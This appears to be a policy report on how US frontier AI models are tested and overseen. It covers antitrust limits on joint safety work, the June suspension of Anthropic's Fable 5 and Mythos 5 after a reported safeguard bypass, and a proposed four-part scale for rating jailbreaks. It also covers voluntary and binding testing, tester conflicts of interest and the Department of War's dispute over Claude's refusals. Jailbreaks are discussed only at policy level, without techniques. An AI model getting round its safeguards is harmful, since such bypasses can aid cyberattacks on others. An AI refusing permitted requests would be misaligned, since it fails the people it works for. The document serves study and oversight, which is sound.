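Companies may still be cautious. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust worries may discourage deeper work on unreleased models. Trade secrets could explain this equally well, since few companies would show a competitor their next product. But official antitrust guidance is hard to get quickly. Just Security notes that the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors are gone, and that an official opinion on a specific plan often takes months.

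The 2015 act has an explicit antitrust exemption, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* limits the exemption to assistance against threats to an information system or the information on it. If a hacking group tries to steal a model's weights, developers can warn each other under the act. The exemption arguably covers a jailbreak that makes a model write attack code, but probably not one that makes it explain a nerve agent, because that threat is to people rather than a computer.

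The act may not last either. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A stopgap law keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the act's liability protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill. That bill was in doubt after the November elections, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Industry groups say the administration's vulnerability clearinghouse depends on the act's protections.

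### Agreements to wait

An agreement between rivals to delay their models carries much more antitrust risk than an exchange of jailbreaks. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but condemn some kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks like one. Safety may not excuse it, since in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

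A company that pauses by itself runs little legal risk because it makes no agreement. Felstead also considers an arrangement in which each developer separately contracts with the same auditor, who tells the other developers to pause when one developer's model fails a test. He finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Features such as verification and penalties for cheating make a pause trustworthy, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. A law that required everyone to pause would mostly remove the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

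Other specialists are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. But the same article describes how European carmakers worked together on cleaning exhaust gases, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers that agreed on a common set of safety tests could similarly agree, openly or not, to do no more.

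In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that the Justice Department was considering whether to update its cyber guidance for AI.

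The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill by the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would settle much of this. Companies could exchange information about AI models that help with weapons, threaten infrastructure or escape human control. They could also agree to delay a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not need its approval. In a lawsuit, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall risk.

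The bill's main weakness is that the notices would stay secret. A small developer harmed by an agreement among its largest competitors might never learn about it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that an unnamed source told Bloomberg the bill had become part of the defence bill. It may therefore share the defence bill's uncertain future.

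### Large, small and open developers

Large developers can bear most of these costs more easily than small ones. Suppose that cleared staff, a secure room and specialist lawyers cost $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual sales and 10% for one with $50 million. A small company rarely has a lead to lose through delay, but if it has nine months of cash left, a 30-day wait uses up about a ninth of it.

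For now, the threshold for covered frontier models probably excludes most small developers, because few of them make models that are unusually good at hacking. A small company that builds a specialised hacking model could still meet it. Small developers would face a bigger danger if passing a test helped in court or was required for government contracts. Companies with established testing agreements would then have an advantage, and an agency with limited staff might test the best-known models first.

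Small companies may also have little say in the rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, but the objection doesn't depend on his motives. The government could partly address it by publishing the terms of testing, paying for secure facilities that any developer can use, and giving small companies the same deadlines as large ones.

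Developers that publish their models' weights have fewer secrets to lose, since anyone will soon be able to download the model, although they may still want to protect their training data and methods. A bad test result is harder for them to deal with. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can add a classifier, watch for misuse or limit a dangerous ability to customers it has checked. None of these measures works once the weights are public, so an open developer has to withhold the weights or remove the ability from the model itself. Even if it removes the ability, outsiders may be able to restore it with further training. The developer also can't recall the weights if testers find the danger after release, so it has more to gain from a test beforehand.

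Joint testing therefore puts open developers at a disadvantage. Much of that disadvantage comes from a real difference in risk, but the part that comes from foreign competition is harder to justify. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale before the British and American testers published anything about it. An American company that held back a similar open model for 30 days could lose users to Moonshot without keeping the ability away from anyone.

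## Voluntary testing and the power to stop a release

A developer that finds these burdens too heavy can in principle refuse to take part, because no federal law requires it to show a new model to the government before release. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their release, and refusing has looked riskier since.

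Testing is voluntary when a developer can decline and lose only the benefits of the test. It is expected when no law requires it but officials have made clear that refusing may have consequences, such as a lost contract or a sudden restriction on the product. It is compelled when a law or official order requires it under threat of a penalty. Within a month of Executive Order 14409, American developers had experienced all three, or something close to it, although Congress had passed no new law.

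### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that blocked risky requests. The classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model*.

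Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

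On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a way around Fable's safeguards that its researchers had reported. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. According to Politico's reconstruction, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official later said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings.

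Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote that they had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or pull the model, and that he refused. Fortune (2026) reported Sacks's claim that the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Politico reported that Amodei asked for more time and information but would not promise to withdraw the model. Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before imposing the controls. They disagree mainly about whether the company had enough information to decide.

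The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

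### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggested that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Even the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. A company source told Reuters that the vulnerabilities were already known and patched (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

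The government described the jailbreak in far more alarming terms. Sacks wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, not on a phone call. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026).

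That answer is hard to reconcile with CAISI's praise for the old and new safeguards, as Anthropic reported it. CAISI may have formed that opinion only after the ban. The NSA may have seen something worse. Or officials may have accepted that the safeguards were strong but decided they were not enough for this model. Outsiders can't tell which without the government's evaluation. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from the company or from people it chose to consult.

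Officials did not necessarily need to show that this particular bypass was harmful. Fable had the underlying abilities of Mythos, and Anthropic had restricted an earlier Mythos model in April, fearing that people would use it to attack computer systems. If outsiders found a small gap within three days, they might soon find a larger one, and by the time a serious jailbreak appeared it could be too late to act. Some observers thought the company had brought this on itself by advertising the danger. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote of Anthropic's publicity, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

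This reasoning is too broad because it applies to every model. Suppose that 1,000 skilled people try to get around a model's safeguards in its first month, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding some narrow bypass. The chance that none of them succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If any bypass justifies a suspension, the government will have grounds to suspend almost every model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that a policy that assumes perfect safeguards may be incompatible with having useful frontier models. A small gap is a reason to look urgently for larger ones, but testers had already spent thousands of hours looking.

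On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day with the new classifier against Amazon's technique.

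The government can fairly claim its pressure produced this fix. But the classifier also flags more coding requests that are harmless, and if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, it blocks something attackers could already get elsewhere.

### From voluntary to expected

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no legal order required this. TechSpot reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, and that the request followed concerns in two White House offices. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model generally in July. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because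 it keeps the best tools from users and defenders.

OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway, but it responded two weeks after a competitor had lost its newest products in an evening. One person familiar with the Anthropic order called it "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House. An administration official said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration.

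In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order. The order says that its testing provisions authorise no licensing requirement, but Kessler was relying on a different law, and a company deciding whether to volunteer has good reason to take his warning seriously.

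For Anthropic, testing is now even closer to being compulsory. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Thomas and colleagues report that he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick's letter does not bind other developers, but Anthropic could now lose a product if it breaks its promises of early access and information-sharing, even though it published them as part of a voluntary standard.

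### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports by publishing a rule that names a technology, and exporters then apply for a licence to send it to certain places. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets the department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used these "is-informed" letters against sales of chips to particular buyers in China. The letters take effect immediately, and the government doesn't publish them.

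Bloomberg obtained Anthropic's letter and published it on 16 June. Lutnick had relied on two provisions. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown found in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that public reports of the models' abilities gave this fear some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person in the world. The regulation concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, while Lutnick's order would also have cut off civilian users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Toronto.

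It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. A customer abroad sends a question to a server and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought BIS lacked this power.

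The government has some plausible replies. The export lawyer Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology. A foreign laboratory could also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which makes access more like possession. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers the distillation argument by comparing the model with an ordinary computer program. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the finished product, yet the regulations don't treat giving that product to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

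Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the narrower theory that dangerous answers, such as attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. This would be a good reason to block those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which the two sides disagreed about.

Even if the department had the authority, it did not publish its reasons. Kessler confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the decision, and said that none had to. The procedure also lacked a standard. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether the department had judged all models in the same way, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. A developer should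 be able to look up the answers before it releases a model.

There was no good way to appeal either. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. Challengers are largely limited to arguing that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The department can therefore take a product away for weeks and restore it before any judge has ruled.

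Mayer Brown suggests a partial remedy under existing law. Once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish them in a temporary category of the export control list. Every developer could then see which features might lead to a model being restricted.

### A standard for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic has tried to supply part of the missing standard by proposing to score each jailbreak on four criteria. The June dispute would have been much clearer if both sides had used such a scale. The table applies the scale to the Amazon bypass, with scores inferred from Anthropic's published account rather than assigned by the company.

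| Criterion | The bypass, on Anthropic's account | Evidence that would have supported the government |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Very low, because weaker models did the same | A task that only a model as strong as Mythos can do |
| Breadth | Low, because it unlocked one kind of defensive work | The same technique working for several kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Possibly high, because the requests were simple | A working attack after one or two tries |
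| Discoverability | Possibly high, because defenders ask similar questions | Instructions already circulating online |

Multiplying the scores would avoid the main weakness of a simple average. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3 and the Amazon bypass scores 0, 1, 3 and 3, for an average of 1.75. A secret technique that unlocks many serious attacks but takes an expert weeks might score 3, 3, 1 and 1, for an average of 2, so the two look almost equally bad. Multiplying gives the bypass 0 and the secret technique 9. This makes more sense because a jailbreak that is easy to find and use adds no danger if attackers can get the same help from another model.

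The scale also needs a designated scorer. Anthropic has an interest in low scores, and Amazon sells computing to both Anthropic and its rivals. CAISI could score jailbreaks if developers gave it the technique and enough access to compare models. It would sometimes need the NSA's help to judge what hostile states can already do.

A bigger gap is that a severity score doesn't determine a remedy. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Any government would want to act well before that. A company could take steps between retraining a classifier and switching off a model for everyone, such as limiting cybersecurity features to vetted customers for a week. A usable standard would match each step to a level of severity and set a deadline for taking it.

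### The case for voluntary testing

People who want to keep testing voluntary had an early success in May 2026. President Trump rejected a draft of the executive order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before it was released to trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won little more than a delay. The review was voluntary in both versions, but Cooksey noted that there was still fear it would become mandatory.

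The main argument for voluntary testing is speed. Models and attacks change within months, and a test that Congress had written into law in 2024 would be nearly useless now. CAISI can change its methods in a week. OpenAI and the government arranged a limited release of GPT-5.6 without waiting for a rule, and the wider release followed within weeks. Cooperation may also produce better information. A law has to list what a company must hand over, and the company's lawyers may treat that list as a maximum. Engineers who trust the testers may show them a strange result that nobody thought to ask for. Kessler similarly said at the July hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

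These advantages explain much of what CAISI and its British counterpart have achieved, but a company can stop volunteering when a test becomes inconvenient. In the Fable case, Anthropic had let both governments attack its safeguards before release, yet this did not protect it when another company raised an alarm. Developers have less commercial reason to cooperate if cooperation gives them no assurance.

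### The case for binding law

A law could give that assurance by applying the same test and procedure to everyone. It would also remove the advantage a company gains by refusing to wait while its rivals do. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules for all.

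The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need approval before a release, and they can challenge fines in the EU's courts.

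Under these rules, a dispute like the one over Fable would probably have begun with a request for information and a formal discussion. Anthropic would have learned what the problem was. But the procedure could take weeks, and a dangerous jailbreak might remain unfixed throughout. A good law would therefore also need an emergency power. It could, for instance, let officials suspend a model for seven days and require them to give a court written reasons if they wanted longer.

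In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already includes the NNSA. Developers would have to take part before releasing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The threshold is public, so developers can work out in advance whether they are covered. As introduced, the bill requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. The department would have to propose a permanent system to Congress, which would then decide what should happen to a model that does badly.

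State laws require less. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require an independent audit or give the state a way to block a release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers safety plans and incident reports. These laws make it harder for a company to hide a known danger, but neither provides the classified knowledge that a weapons test may need.

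Both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for federal law. OpenAI wants independent audits and a stronger CAISI. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei went further in an essay published days before the June letter, writing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic again supported such a power if the process was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Anthropic's position is consistent, but a large company can afford a statutory process more easily than a small one. Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

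After the controls ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, asked what the government would do about Chinese models that are equally dangerous but have weaker safeguards. A law requiring testing can cover foreign models that companies sell in the country, as the EU's does, but it can't do much about weights that anyone can download.

### The case against any government veto

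Others think the government should have no say over releases. People use AI models to write, learn and argue, so a government that can withdraw a model may also be able to control what people can read. American courts have been more hostile to prior restraints, which are official bans on speech before anyone has heard it, than to punishment afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Legion LegalTech argues in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which American sanctions law generally protects from government control.

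Opponents of a veto also point to the 1990s, when the government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, which now protects ordinary banking and shopping. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the licensing of encryption source code was a prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

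The danger of abuse may be their most persuasive point. When the June letter arrived, Anthropic was already fighting the Department of War in court. Sacks denied any connection, and there is no proof of one. But without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor the officials could show whether the company had been treated fairly. Even a well-meant suspension can do harm, because it takes a tool from defenders who were using it to repair their systems.

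The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. This limit applies to downloadable weights but not to a model like Fable, which runs on servers Anthropic controls or rents. Anthropic switched it off worldwide in less than five hours.

The comparison with speech is also incomplete. A court may well treat an agent that breaks into a hospital's network differently from an essay about hacking, because the agent is acting and the essay is only speech. Judges have occasionally accepted prior restraints even on text. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Punishment afterwards, the usual alternative to a prior restraint, is a poor remedy for an attack that kills thousands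 of people.

People who accept a government veto can still learn from this tradition. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law for lacking basic protections. It held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, must decide quickly or go to court, and must leave the final decision to a judge who rules promptly. The June letter met none of these conditions, but a statute on AI models could meet all of them and would then have a much better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

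Opponents of any veto also have to account for the powers that officials already claim. If Congress passes nothing, Kessler's bureau can still veto a release by sending another letter, without having to meet any standard, unless a court rules that access to a model is not an export.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September avoids this question. The signatories promised four layers of control:

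1. The company monitors what its models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, although his company has a testing agreement with CAISI.

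None of the four layers is a government test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or method, so one company's auditor could spend months attacking a model while another's spends a week reviewing documents. Each company also hires its own auditor. Shareholders accept this for company accounts, but financial auditors follow detailed common standards and face penalties for bad work.

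Under the timetable agreed on 3 December, each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, announce a process for putting internal controls in place, and hire its auditor. CNA reports that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, the day the minimum standards are due.

This timetable leaves little to review at the first meeting. A company could adopt its minimum standards on the last day of January and have its board committee approve them the same day, before the auditor had tested anything. Later meetings will matter more, particularly the first at which an auditor reports that a model almost ready for release has failed. Under the accord, the company decides whether to release that model.

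## Conflicts of interest among companies, agencies and allied governments

An auditor hired by a developer, as under the White House accord, has an obvious reason to please that developer. Government testers don't depend on the company for their fees, but they may have other reasons to prefer one result to another. A test is independent if nobody who stands to gain or lose from the result can change it or hide it. Five questions help to judge how close a test comes to this:

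1. Who sets the standard?
2. Who runs the test?
3. Who pays for it?
4. Who can suppress the result?
5. Who gains from it?

In many cities, the health department writes the hygiene rules for restaurants, sends its own inspector, pays the inspector from taxes and publishes the score. The restaurant benefits from a good score but controls none of these steps. If it could choose the inspector and withhold a bad report, diners would learn little from a good score, even if the inspector was honest.

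Anyone who can suppress test results can mislead the public, even if the testers are honest and every published report is true. Suppose testers find serious problems in eight of 20 models, or 40%. If somebody withholds four of those eight reports, the public will see 16 reports, only four of which (25%) describe a serious problem, and will underestimate the danger.

### Companies and the agencies that test them

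CAISI and UK AISI mostly choose and run their own tests, and taxpayers pay for most of the work. Developers have influence because they can delay an agency's access to a model, refuse to remove its safeguards, or limit how much their engineers help.

Critics worry that this leads to capture, in which an agency gradually comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. This can happen without bribery. Suppose a company gives evaluators two weeks with a model, and they publish an embarrassing flaw. If the company gives them only one week with its next model, they may start to prefer tests that companies don't mind.

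The cost of computing power creates a similar dependence on developers. One run by GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's simulated company network cost $168, so a test of 500 runs would cost $84,000. Ten such tests on each of ten models would cost $8.4 million. CAISSI receives $10 million a year for all its work, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. With that budget, the centre has to accept free computing power from developers or run far fewer large tests.

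Developers can argue that no useful test is possible without their help, and they are largely right, since only the company can cleanly remove a model's refusals. An agency that needs this help can still be fairly independent if the company has to give it on fixed terms, just as a tax inspector needs a company's books but the company doesn't choose which years she sees. For example, every developer could promise the agency the same number of weeks with the final version of a model, regardless of what the agency said about the developer's previous model. Developers could also pay into a common fund for computing, and the agency would decide how to divide it among its tests.

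Conflicts of interest among staff are harder to deal with. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it, and the former head of the American testing institute later joined Anthropic. Requiring evaluators to wait a year before taking such a job would help, but it would also discourage some of the few people who can do the work.

An agency's interests don't always favour the company, because the agency may get a bigger budget if it finds something frightening. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which could be because it wants competent testers or because it expects friendly ones.

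### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

A government that tests AI models may also be a customer of their developers. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, first used Claude for military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks.

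In January 2026 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, department spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

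If so, the two sides failed to agree on limits that would have ruled out only things the department said it didn't want to do. But they also disagreed about who should decide which uses to allow. An officer planning an operation doesn't want to learn halfway through that the supplier defines "autonomous" more broadly than the military does. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

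A developer can reasonably reply that the law may permit a use the model can't yet perform safely, and that the developer may know this better than the customer does. If the developer can't set limits, it can't keep its safety promises when a powerful customer objects.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning its products might endanger the systems that use them. His department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in work for the department. The government had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions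 for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Two courts and two answers

The government had relied on two statutes for the ban, and Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin paused it in March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, called her decision a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

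On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on three grounds, summarised by the law firm Jones Walker. The government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. It had in effect barred the company permanently without the notice and hearing the Constitution requires. Hegseth had also exceeded his powers, because the statute in that case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Anthropic had openly enforced limits in a contract.

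The appeals court in Washington disagreed about the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. In his view the act doesn't require a bad motive, because it applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the reason.

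Katsas also found that the department had good reason to worry. Claude had refused government users' requests, and the department and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. He wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

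Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out two weaknesses in the government's evidence. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had already resolved the refusals that the court cited.

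The rulings conflict less than they seem to because the statutes define the risk differently. Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. This is fairly close to what Lin said the department could have done, except that Anthropic is still officially a national security risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major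 cases since 2018.

### Opening a model to a government that may punish its limits

The appeals court's reasoning matters for joint testing because developers build many safeguards the way Anthropic built its limits, by training a model to refuse. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the government could now use the act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that no company could keep its safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation. The group included several senior Democrats but had served under both parties, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

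A government test can produce the evidence for such a designation. Suppose evaluators give a model 500 hacking tasks and it refuses 60. A safety team would take the refusals as evidence that the safeguards work, but a military buyer could see 60 cases in which the product might fail. Evaluators may also have a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which a customer who dislikes the safeguards would want to use.

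Separating the agencies that test models from those that buy them would help, but they are poorly separated now. The NSA, which judges models' cyber capabilities, belongs to the Department of War. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. Just Security reported speculation at the time that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the earlier dispute. Even without proof, a developer can't easily rule out retaliation when the departments that test its models can also punish it.

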